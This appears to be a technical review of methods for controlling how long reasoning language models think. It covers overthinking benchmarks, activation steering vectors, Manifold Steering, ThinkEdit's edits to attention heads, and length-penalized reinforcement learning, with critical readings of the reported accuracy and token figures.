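# Controlling how long reasoning models think: activation edits and length-penalized reinforcement learning

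## Reasoning length, overthinking and how they are measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this approach widely known, and it greatly improved accuracy on competition mathematics and programming. The chains are often longer than the problem needs and sometimes too short. Researchers have tried to control their length in two main ways. One is to edit the model's internal activations as it writes, or the weights of a few of its components beforehand. The other is to train the model further with a reward that takes length into account.

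Length matters because models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a chain of 8,000 tokens takes at least eight times the computation of a chain of 1,000. Providers also charge by the token. In their survey *Stop Overthinking*, Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) give a price of $60 per million tokens for o1, so 8,000 tokens cost 48 cents. In March 2025 they asked two open models whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 19 seconds to answer correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 took 42.

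### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer. The standard example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested several models on the question in its title. The reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview used 901 tokens and solved the sum thirteen times, although the first solution was already correct and took only 39 tokens. On three sets of mathematics problems, more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer reached it in their first solution.

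Redundant reasoning wastes money and can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains off after each step and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They call overthinking verbose when the model reaches the right answer and keeps it to the end, and harmful when it later loses that answer. In their tests, early stopping removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but little of the harmful kind.

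*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a finer version of the same procedure to six models, sampling 16 answers at every cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On competition mathematics, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, while on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after it and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. Both studies used the answer key, which no working system has, to find the best stopping point, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the accuracy at that point. The figures are therefore better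 read as an upper limit on what perfect stopping could recover from those chains than as an achievable gain.

Underthinking has two meanings in the literature. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a reasoning chain that is too short for a hard question. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for dropping a promising approach too early and starting another, which makes the chain longer. In the second paper's tests, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach far more often. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one approach that other models, used as judges, rated as one that would have led to the solution. A long chain can therefore still be underthought in the second sense, so a token count does not detect it.

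### Two places to change the length

A reasoning model is a transformer, a stack of layters through which every token passes. Each token has a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads, small units within a layer, bring in information from earlier tokens. Because layers update the residual stream by addition, researchers can change it by adding a vector of their own. A steering vector is a direction that, when added during generation, shifts the model towards shorter or longer reasoning, and the steering strength is the number that multiplies it. A weight edit is a one-time change to chosen weights, such as those of a few attention heads, and neither method trains the model's weights.

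The other way to control reasoning length is to change the training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and each complete response is called a rollout. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer against the known one, so a correct rollout might earn 1 and an incorrect one 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others for the same question. A length penalty changes the score so that the shorter of two correct rollouts earns more. Training builds this preference for shorter responses into the weights, so the finished model needs nothing extra at run time.

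### Measures and benchmarks

The basic measure of length is mean tokens, the average number generated per response over a benchmark. Token saving is the percentage by which that average falls relative to the unmodified model:

token saving = 100 × (original mean tokens − new mean tokens) / original mean tokens

Chen and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview used 48.6% fewer tokens on one benchmark, which would take its average from 2,408 tokens to about 1,240. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and changes in it are best stated in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 76%, for example, is 4 percentage points, or 5% of the original figure. Users care more about response time than token count, but *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) notes that most studies leave out latency because it depends so heavily on hardware and software.

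Saving and accuracy should be judged together, since a model that answers immediately saves nearly all of its reasoning, whatever its accuracy. The accuracy-length frontier is the set of results for which no other method is both shorter and more accurate. Whole models can be compared in the same way, as in these measurements by Chen and colleagues. The first two models are conventional and the last two are reasoning models.

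| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mean tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.6% | 220 | 75.4% | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 95.8% | 317 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 773 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

On GSM8K, the easier set, QwQ-32B-Preview is off the length-accuracy frontier because Qwen2.5-Math gives shorter and more accurate answers. On MATH-500, all four models are on the frontier, and the long chains improve accuracy considerably.

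Some researchers prefer a single score. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of a model's scores on an overthinking test and an underthinking test, which is low if either score is low. Anthropic's Sonnet 4, run without thinking, gets 97.4 on the overthinking test and 32.1 on the underthinking test, for a combined 48.3. A single score makes models easier to rank, but it doesn't show whether overthinking or underthinking lowered the result.

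Four mathematics benchmarks are common in this field. GSM8K, the easiest, has 1,319 test word problems that a middle-school pupil should be able to solve with basic arithmetic. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the MATH dataset, drawn from high-school competitions in seven subjects and graded from level 1 to level 5. The AMC set comes from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose best scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, the hardest of the four. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 96.4% on both sets in the table, scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 in tests by Wang and colleagues. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and small differences between methods on it deserve suspicion even when researchers average many samples per problem.

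Most experiments use small open models. Zhu and Li find that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on reasoning chains from the larger R1, are among the most popular. They take little compute to train and to examine internally, but it is uncertain how far results on them carry over to much larger models.

### Long chains and wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Su and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, on GSM8K and MATH. On MATH, R1-Distill's right answers averaged 2,907 tokens and its wrong ones 6,521; DeepScaleR's averaged 2,460 and 6,106. The correlation between length and accuracy was about −0.7 for both models. The extra tokens did not necessarily cause the errors, so shorter chains might not be more accurate.

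The conclusion does not follow, because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 2,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 6,000 tokens each and gets 30 right. Even if length has no effect on correctness, the wrong answers average about 5,730 tokens and the right ones 2,960, which is close to the gap measured on MATH. Su and colleagues found a matching pattern when they sorted questions by how often each model solved them. Questions solved ten times out of ten had the shortest answers, and those never solved had the longest.

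*Know When to Stop* (2026) pools 960 chains on AIME 2024, 32 for each of the 30 problems, and reports that accuracy falls steadily with length. The paper says this confirms that the additional computation is largely unproductive. But sorting the chains by length also tends to sort them by problem, so the decline may partly reflect differences between problems.

A better comparison uses answers to the same question. Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest and computed accuracy at each rank. For R1-Distill, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR, it peaked at the shortest on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning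 chains get longer.

Even this leaves two problems. The study capped answers at 8,000 tokens and counted a chain as wrong if it hit the cap before reaching an answer, so some of the longest chains failed automatically. Errors may also cause longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. A chain that has gone wrong continues because it hasn't reached an answer, and cutting it short would not produce one.

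Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied 16 chains per question from each of ten models. They too found that shorter chains were usually more accurate, but the share of steps spent in abandoned branches predicted errors more reliably than length did. They then took wrong chains, deleted a failed branch and let the model continue from that point. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first failed branch raised the success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. This is causal evidence that removing failed branches helps, but it doesn't support methods that trim good and bad steps alike.

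Testing whether shorter answers help requires an intervention that shortens them. Su and colleagues sampled two answers per question and trained their models to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was correct. Mean tokens fell by roughly 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a marked decline. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, while correct answers shrank by 10% to 25%. This supports the claim that these models can give shorter answers with little loss of accuracy, but not the stronger claim that shorter answers make them more accurate.

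*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward that subtracts a length term from correctness, and broke down the results by difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the original model nearly always or almost never solved, but it rose on many of those solved between a quarter and half of the time. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, since questions grouped by a noisy first score tend to score closer to the average when measured again. Still, it seems right that length should matter most on questions the model solves only some of the time.

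### A shorter default, a dial and a stated budget

"Controlling length" covers three different aims, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the others.

The simplest form of length control is a shorter default, where the user sends the same prompt as before and gets a shorter chain without changing any settings. The right measures for this are the tokens saved and the change in accuracy. He et al. distinguish uniform shortening from adaptive methods, which try to use tokens on the questions that benefit from them. Averages over a whole benchmark will not show this difference.

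A dial is a number, such as steering strength, that an operator can change while the model is in use to raise or lower its average reasoning length. It doesn't fix the token count, so the same setting could save a third of the tokens on one benchmark and a tenth on another. Testing a dial means running the model at several settings and plotting accuracy against tokens for each. Varying the weight on a length penalty can produce a similar-looking curve, but that weight can't be changed after training, so each point on the curve is a separately trained model with its own default length.

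The most demanding aim is to make the model keep to a token budget set by the user. Length-conditioned training teaches this directly. As Sui and colleagues describe it, L1 adds the words "Think for N tokens" to the prompt and bases the reward on the gap between N and the actual length. Mean token count can mislead here, since two answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens average 1,000 although one of them exceeds a limit of 1,000. Zhu and Li list a stricter measure, Hard-k Concise Accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and no longer than k tokens. Keeping to a budget doesn't guarantee efficiency, because a model trained to match the requested length exactly should write 4,000 tokens about 2 plus 3 if the prompt asks for that many.

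## Adding a length direction to a model's activations

To change reasoning length with activation steering, a researcher collects long and short chains of thought and records the residual stream as the model processes each one. The researcher then subtracts the average activation for the short chains from the average for the long ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model writes new answers.

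### The difference of means

Take one layer and one token position in each chain, and call the residual stream at that point the state h. The steering vector v is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean of h over the long chains) − (mean of h over the short chains)

During generation, with α as the steering strength, the model continues from the altered state h′:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose that every state is the sum of a part common to all chains, a part that only long chains have, and random variation. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the common part, and the random part shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of chains. The part specific to long chains remains, along with anything else that differs systematically between the two sets. For example, v also contains difficulty if the long chains come from harder questions, and position if their states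 are recorded further into the text.

Real states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the long chains average (2, 1) and the short ones average (1, 3). Then v = (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2). With a strength of −0.5, a state of (1.5, 2), halfway between the averages, moves to

(1.5, 2) − 0.5 × (1, −2) = (1, 3)

which is exactly the short average. A strength of +0.5 would move the same state to the long average. A strength of −1 would move it to (0.5, 4), well past the short average and possibly into a region the model never reaches by itself.

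The sign depends only on the order of subtraction, which varies between research groups. Papers also use different scales for strength, so a strength of 4 in one method does not necessarily have a stronger effect than 0.4 in another.

### A vector from fast and slow responses

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, got both long and short reasoning from the same model by changing the first word of its reasoning. The shortest MATH-500 responses from the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model tended to open with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the reasoning to begin with "To" made responses 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, and 3.3 times shorter in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the two models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy. A steering vector can produce lengths between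 these two extremes.

To build the vector, Lin and colleagues had each model answer 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset in both the fast and slow styles, and kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. They cut each fast response after its first two steps and cut the matching slow response at the end of whichever step brought it closest to the same length. Matching the lengths keeps the vector from encoding position in the text. Using only the openings excludes signs that the reasoning is about to end, which could make a steered model stop too soon. Both responses in a pair answer the same question, so the effect of question difficulty largely cancels out.

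Lin and colleagues then used principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a difference of means. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It first subtracts the average, which would remove a difference that all the pairs share, so they reversed the sign of half the differences. This brought the average close to zero and made the shared difference the main source of variation. When the shared difference is large compared with the variation between pairs, the result points almost the same way as the difference of means.

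The direction separated held-out fast and slow states almost perfectly in the later layers, so the vector was added there, at every token. In the 7B model, for example, these were layers 19 to 27 of 28. The vector points from slow to fast, so positive strengths shorten the chain of thought.

| Model | Strength | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 mean tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 mean tokens |
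|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 0 | 92.9% | 3,404 | 52.5% | 12,451 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 4 | 91.4% | 2,785 | 50.4% | 10,943 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 16 | 81.1% | 1,411 | 41.7% | 6,233 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0 | 94.2% | 2,947 | 69.2% | 10,680 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 4 | 92.0% | 2,089 | 60.8% | 8,000 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 16 | 74.3% | 721 | 21.7% | 1,784 |
| QwQ-32B | 0 | 97.4% | 4,305 | 76.7% | 13,627 |
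| QwQ-32B | 4 | 97.2% | 3,921 | 76.2% | 12,192 |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 96.6% | 3,444 | 71.2% | 11,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 96.8% | 5,456 | 75.0% | 14,754 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 97.1% | 5,031 | 73.8% | 14,131 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 95.8% | 4,384 | 73.3% | 12,840 |

The same strength has very different effects on different models. On MATH-500, a strength of 16 cut QwQ-32B's token use by 20% and its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. It cut R1-Distill 32B's token use by 76% and its accuracy by 19.9 points. The accuracy loss also varies by task. At strength 4, R1-Distill 32B lost 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 8.4 on AIME. An operator would therefore need to measure the tradeoff between length and accuracy separately for each model, and preferably for each kind of task.

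Lin and colleagues also compared steering with cutting off the unsteered chain at the same number of tokens and forcing an answer. Steering made better use of those tokens, scoring 8.2 points higher on average at strength 4 and 11.4 points higher at strength 16.

Negative strengths made the models think longer. At a strength of −4, accuracy rose by 1.46 points on average across models and benchmarks. R1-Distill 7B went from 92.9% to 94.1% on MATH-500 while using 23% more tokens.

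### Choosing the tokens and the strength

A constant strength affects easy and hard parts of a solution equally, so Lin and colleagues tried varying it within a single chain. At each token, they compared the next-word predictions implied by the early layers with those of the final layer, assuming that a large gap marks difficult reasoning. When the gap rose well above its average over the last eight tokens, they lowered the strength to −4 to slow the model down. Otherwise, they raised it by 2 per token to a maximum of 4.

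Across four models and four benchmarks, this adaptive rule raised accuracy by 1.26 points and reduced token use by 8.56%. On MATH-500, R1-Distill 7B reached 93.7% accuracy using 3,123 tokens with the adaptive rule, compared with 91.4% using 2,785 tokens at a constant strength of 4.

As a control, they set the strength to −4 or 4 by coin flip, which gave 93.4% with 3,863 tokens. This does not fully isolate the value of good timing, because the coin flip's strength averages zero, whereas the adaptive rule returns to 4 within four tokens of each slowdown and probably stays at 4 for most of the chain. A better control would shuffle the strengths that the adaptive rule used.

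Another option is to leave the state unchanged at most tokens. SEAL, for instance, shifts it only at the breaks between steps. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) intervened at a step boundary only when the model seemed to be going wrong. They used the Llama 3.1 8B family and a prompt that made the model label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They computed the average state before each step across correct solutions to GSM8K training problems, and treated the sequence of averages as an ideal path. If a new solution strayed too far from this path, they moved the state part of the way back.

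Accuracy on six-step GSM8K problems rose from 75.44% to 83.04% but barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. This kind of steering targets correctness rather than length, but it shows that a few well-placed edits can be enough to change a model's performance.

Activation-Steered Compression limits the strength by how much it disturbs the model's predictions. It takes its vector from only 50 pairs of verbose and concise chains, and caps the strength with a limit on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions p and q over the possible next tokens,

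KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

If steering changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. A limit of 0.05 would require a lower steering strength.

A KL limit is comparable across models, unlike a raw strength. But it only limits how much the edit changes the next-token prediction, and small shifts can add up over thousands of tokens and make the final answer less accurate. Fifty pairs also give a noisier vector than the 4,000 that Lin and colleagues used, with about nine times the random error if the pairs vary equally in both cases.

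### Manifold Steering

In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem of noise in the vector. They generated five responses to each of 20,000 mathematics questions. A question went into the redundant set if all five responses exceeded 16,000 tokens and contained more than 20 hesitation words such as "wait". It went into the concise set if all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained no hesitation words. They kept 500 questions in each set and used 100 from each to compute a difference of means.

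They did not add the resulting vector. Instead, they scaled it to unit length, giving a direction r, and removed part of whatever the state already had along it:

r = v / |v|

h′ = h − α(r · h)r

The term r · h measures how far the state extends along r. A strength of 0.3 removes 30% of that component, 1 removes all of it, and anything above 1 reverses its sign. Huang and colleagues applied this edit at every layer and token.

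Removing a state's component along r moves the state towards zero along r, rather than towards the short average as adding a negative vector does. In the two-dimensional example, removing the whole component along (1, −2) takes the state (1.5, 2) to (2, 1), which is the long average. Removal shortens reasoning only if the state's component along r is positive, which depends on the model.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding the direction shortened reasoning, but only up to a certain strength. On MATH-500, R1-Distill 7B's token count fell as they raised the strength, levelled off, and then climbed nearly back to its starting value at strengths above 1.5. The extra tokens were not reasoning; when asked what power of 4 equals 8, for example, the model wrote a 1 followed by an endless row of zeros.

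Huang and colleagues attribute this collapse to parts of v that have nothing to do with overthinking. Their remedy starts from the observation that a model's states do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. In R1-Distill 7B, ten principal components accounted for more than 70% of the variance. These components span a flat, low-dimensional subspace, which serves as an approximation of the "manifold" in the method's name. Manifold Steering projects v onto it before using it. If U is the matrix whose columns are the chosen components, the new direction is

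r_M = UUᵀv / |UUᵀv|

In two dimensions, if the recorded states varied mainly along (1, −1), projecting v = (1, −2) onto that direction would give (1.5, −1.5) and discard the remainder, (−0.5, −0.5).

They also derive how much noise the projection removes. With C for the covariance of the states, P = UUᵀ for the projection and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two sets, the expected squared size of the discarded noise is

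tr[(I − P)(C/n₁ + C/n₂)]

This adds up the sampling error over every dimension outside the subspace. There are thousands of these dimensions, so small errors can add up to a large one. Doubling both sample sizes halves the total, so collecting more chains also reduces the noise in the vector. The derivation also assumes that the true overthinking direction lies entirely inside the subspace, but PCA keeps the directions in which states differ most, and those are not necessarily the ones that affect length.

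The behavioural evidence is more convincing than the theory. With the projected direction, token use kept falling as the steering strength rose, and a strength of 0.5 saved 77.1% of tokens on MATH-500. Accuracy declined at that setting, so Huang and colleagues chose 0.3 for the 7B model. The table gives their results for four R1-Distill models, showing accuracy before and after steering, with the token saving in brackets.

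| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 76.7% → 77.2% (71%) | 76.4% → 78.6% (27%) | 70.0% → 72.5% (12%) | 26.7% → 30.0% (11%) |
| 7B | 87.5% → 87.6% (62%) | 88.2% → 88.4% (41%) | 87.5% → 87.5% (24%) | 50.0% → 53.3% (22%) |
| 8B | 82.7% → 82.8% (55%) | 87.8% → 88.0% (28%) | 85.0% → 85.0% (23%) | 33.3% → 50.0% (16%) |
| 14B | 93.2% → 93.6% (41%) | 92.8% → 92.8% (41%) | 90.0% → 90.0% (26%) | 66.7% → 63.3% (19%) |

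The GSM8K results are the strongest because the savings are large and the benchmark has over a thousand questions. Most of the AIME changes are a single problem. The 8B model's jump from 33.3% to 50.0% is five problems, but two rival methods in the same experiment also raised that model to 46.7%, so an unusually poor unsteered run may explain much of it. Huang and colleagues also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, which gives shorter chains a better chance of finishing.

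The MATH-500 figures are probably too optimistic as well, because Huang and colleagues used scores on that benchmark to choose both the layer and the strength. For the 7B model, a direction from layer 27 gave 88.4% accuracy with 2,239 tokens, while one from layer 25 gave 72.2% with 1,070. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to repeat this search, and picking a layer close to the best one could still give much lower accuracy.

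### How far steering can go

Projection extends the useful range of a vector, but every steering method seems to have a limit. Sun and colleagues measured one for a vector they built by averaging the difference between the model's state just before the final answer and its states just before each step. Adding this vector makes the model answer sooner, and subtracting it makes the model reason longer.

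Length changed fairly steadily with strength up to 0.8 in either direction. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by about 1 point, and at strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of responses fell into loops. Beyond about 0.8, the model began to repeat the content of its steps without making progress.

The rebound that Huang and colleagues saw with their raw vector looks like the same kind of failure. In both cases, the token count rises because the model repeats itself. A plot of length against edit strength can make the edit appear to work even after the text has become useless, so researchers also need to check accuracy and repetition.

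The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 come from tests of Sun and colleagues' vector on their models. The models' reasoning chains were also short, with a median of four steps on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned Llama and five for the R1-distilled version. A disturbance that is harmless over five steps could accumulate over a chain of 10,000 tokens.

### Does the model plan its length in advance?

If a single direction controls length, the model may set the length of its reasoning before writing anything. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, after the model had read the question but before it had written anything. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict how many reasoning tokens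 would follow. On held-out MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8, and predictions were more accurate when the probe used later layers.

Next they looked for a direction in the activations that could explain the prediction. They subtracted the average state for MATH's easiest problems, level 1, from the average for each of the four higher levels. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the harder problems needed.

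Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors and added the result at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning but barely changed the length of the final answer. Moderate positive strengths improved some scores. R1-Distill 7B's score rose from 50.42% to 55.00% on AIME 2024 and from 92.17% to 92.65% on MATH-500.

Shortening responses could greatly reduce accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a strength of −0.2 cut R1-Distill 7B's tokens from 6,998 to 1,022 and its accuracy from 33.92% to 5.66%. Random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so many of the shortened responses probably contained no usable answer. Even a strength of −0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points while cutting tokens by only 11%.

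The probe can predict length from the starting state, but it's less clear that the model has made a plan. Harder problems get longer answers, so a probe that recovered only difficulty would still do well on a dataset with five difficulty levels. A person could also predict which questions will need more work by reading them. Predicting length among questions of the same level would be a more demanding test.

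The steering experiment also doesn't show whether the length of the reasoning is fixed before it starts or determined step by step. Sheng and colleagues added their vector at every position, which could change the length in either case. If the length is fixed in advance, changing only the state before the first reasoning token should be enough.

### What successful steering shows about the mechanism

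If adding a vector shortens a model's chain of thought, that shows the vector can change length, but not that the model uses the same direction without the edit. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens for each unit of its first coordinate and ignores the second. Its long chains have average activations of (2, 1) and 2,000 tokens, while its short chains average (1, 3) and 1,000 tokens. The difference between the two averages is v = (1, −2). Adding −0.5v lowers the first coordinate by 0.5 and saves 500 tokens, even though the model's own length direction is (1, 0) and the larger component of v has no effect.

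Real steering vectors can have the same problem, because the two sides of each of the four contrasts differ in more than length. Lin and colleagues compared two styles of opening, Sheng and colleagues compared hard questions with easy ones, and Sun and colleagues compared the middle of a solution with its end.

Huang and colleagues recorded the redundant states partway through a response, at the word "wait", and the concise states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their vector could therefore encode position, difficulty or the word "wait" itself. Steering with it largely removed hesitation words from the output, which is consistent with a direction for either overthinking or saying "wait".

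Even within one method, different vectors can shorten responses. Lin and colleagues recomputed their vector from the first token of each response and from the end of the entire chain. At strength 8, the original and both alternatives shortened R1-Distill 7B's GPQA-Diamond responses from 6,189 tokens to between 3,712 and 5,326. Computing the angles between such vectors in a single model would help show whether they share an underlying direction or shorten responses in different ways.

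Sheng and colleagues come closest to describing a mechanism. They found that negative steering raised the model's score for the token that ends the reasoning, and positive steering lowered it. The effect on this token was much larger than on randomly chosen ones. To test whether changing that score alone would have the same effect as steering, they multiplied it by a constant. With a factor of 2, R1-Distill 7B's reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its final answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens as the model moved its reasoning into them, and accuracy dropped from 92.18% to 56.20%. They conclude that the changed score is a result of planning, not its cause.

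That claim is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. Multiplying a score by 2 raises it when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so the intervention was inconsistent as well as narrow. Adding a small constant would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the vector works only by making the model stop sooner. Positive steering also raised the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

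Some of the paper's own results are hard to reconcile with a simple length direction. If a larger component along the vector meant a longer plan, positive strengths should always lengthen the chain. But a strength of +0.2 shortened R1-Distill 14B's chains on GPQA-Diamond from 6,366 tokens to 5,137. On a code-generation benchmark, both positive and negative strengths shortened the same model's chains.

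Stronger evidence would show that the model depends on the direction. A researcher could remove it from the state before reasoning begins and check whether the model still thinks longer about hard questions than easy ones. Another test would copy the component along the direction from a hard question into an easy one, without rescaling it, and compare the extra tokens with the usual difference in length between the two. It would also help to know which parts of the model add to the activations along this direction, and ThinkEdit and Steer2Edit work at the level of such parts by editing their weights.

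## Editing attention heads and weights

An attention head adds to the residual stream through its own output matrix, so a single edit to that matrix changes everything the head adds afterwards. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) edited a few heads in the R1-Distill models to lengthen chains of thought that were too short, whereas most work on overthinking tries to shorten reasoning. They had noticed that responses with very little reasoning were often wrong, with accuracy about 20% lower on the hardest MATH problems.

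Their detailed results only partly support this, because very short reasoning was a problem only for some models on some problems. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of responses were more accurate than average for all three models they tested. On MATH's level-5 problems, the 8B model's accuracy was 78.64% on its shortest 5% of responses and 85.49% overall, while the 1.5B model's was 91.52% on its shortest 5% and 75.48% overall.

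### Steering with very long and very short chains

The San Diego group built its direction from each model's responses to 1,000 GSM8K training problems, using a long set of chains with more than 1,000 tokens and a short set with fewer than 100. The group averaged the residual stream over every token of each chain, then took the difference between the two sets' means. It did this twice at every layer, once after the attention heads and once after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The two sets contain different problems, so the direction may encode difficulty as well as length.

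Before editing any weights, they added the vector at every layer with strengths from −0.08 to 0.08. They tested this on 200 GSM8K problems and 140 level-5 MATH problems. Positive strengths lengthened the reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points but lowered the 1.5B model's by about the same amount. On MATH, accuracy showed no clear trend. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy in every model on both sets.

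That result is worse than the one Huang and colleagues got with Manifold Steering, which shortened reasoning on GSM8K without reducing accuracy. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues contrasted hesitant chains with concise ones, whereas ThinkEdit's short set contains chains that may skip the working. On a question about the share of students in a hip-hop class, the model steered towards short reasoning wrote only a plan (find the first group, subtract it, find the next) and did no arithmetic until its final answer. It got that question right, but a model that plans without calculating has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

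Sun and colleagues also steered one MLP layer at a time, with strengths of −1 and 1. Steering the middle layers affected length and accuracy the most, so they looked there for the components responsible.

### Removing the direction from a few heads

To find those components, Sun and colleagues averaged what each attention head writes to the residual stream over all the reasoning tokens in the short set. They then measured how far the average points in the short direction:

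score of a head = (mean output of the head) · (−v)

Here v is the length direction for that layer, scaled to unit length and pointing from short to long reasoning. A high score means that the head tends to push the model towards short reasoning. Only a few heads scored highly, most of them in the middle layers.

The first version of ThinkEdit edits the top 2% of heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so this is about 20 of them, and their output matrices hold roughly 0.1% of the model's parameters. If W is a head's output matrix and I is the identity matrix, the edit is

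W → W(I − vvᵀ)

This removes the part of the head's output that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the head writes (−1, −2) at some token. The component along v is

(−1)(0.6) + (−2)(0.8) = −2.2

so the head was pushing by 2.2 in the short direction. Subtracting −2.2v gives

(−1, −2) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24)

which is at right angles to v.

The projection removes this component whatever its sign. If the same head writes (1, 2) at another token, it pushes by 2.2 towards longer reasoning, and the edit removes that push too, leaving (−0.32, 0.24). The method works only because the chosen heads push towards short reasoning on average. Manifold Steering applies the same operation to the whole residual stream, so it removes the direction no matter which part of the model wrote it. After ThinkEdit, by contrast, the other 98% of heads and all the MLPs can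 still write along v.

### What ThinkEdit changed

Sun and colleagues ran every benchmark ten times, with a limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens. They left out the usual instruction to reason step by step, which may have made terse responses more common than in ordinary use. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.15% → 83.34% | 82.26% → 88.97% | 90.80% → 93.50% |
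| MMLU elementary mathematics | 68.52% → 86.24% | 96.01% → 96.08% | 95.08% → 96.53% |
| MATH level 1 | 93.00% → 93.89% | 93.46% → 94.12% | 96.32% → 96.50% |
| MATH level 5 | 75.48% → 74.94% | 85.49% → 85.91% | 90.25% → 91.15% |
| MATH-500 | 82.22% → 82.74% | 87.26% → 87.60% | 91.48% → 91.78% |

The improvement on GSM8K is convincing because it appears in all three models and is much larger than the variation between runs. On MATH-500 the gains are smaller than that variation, and on level-5 problems the 1.5B model got slightly worse.

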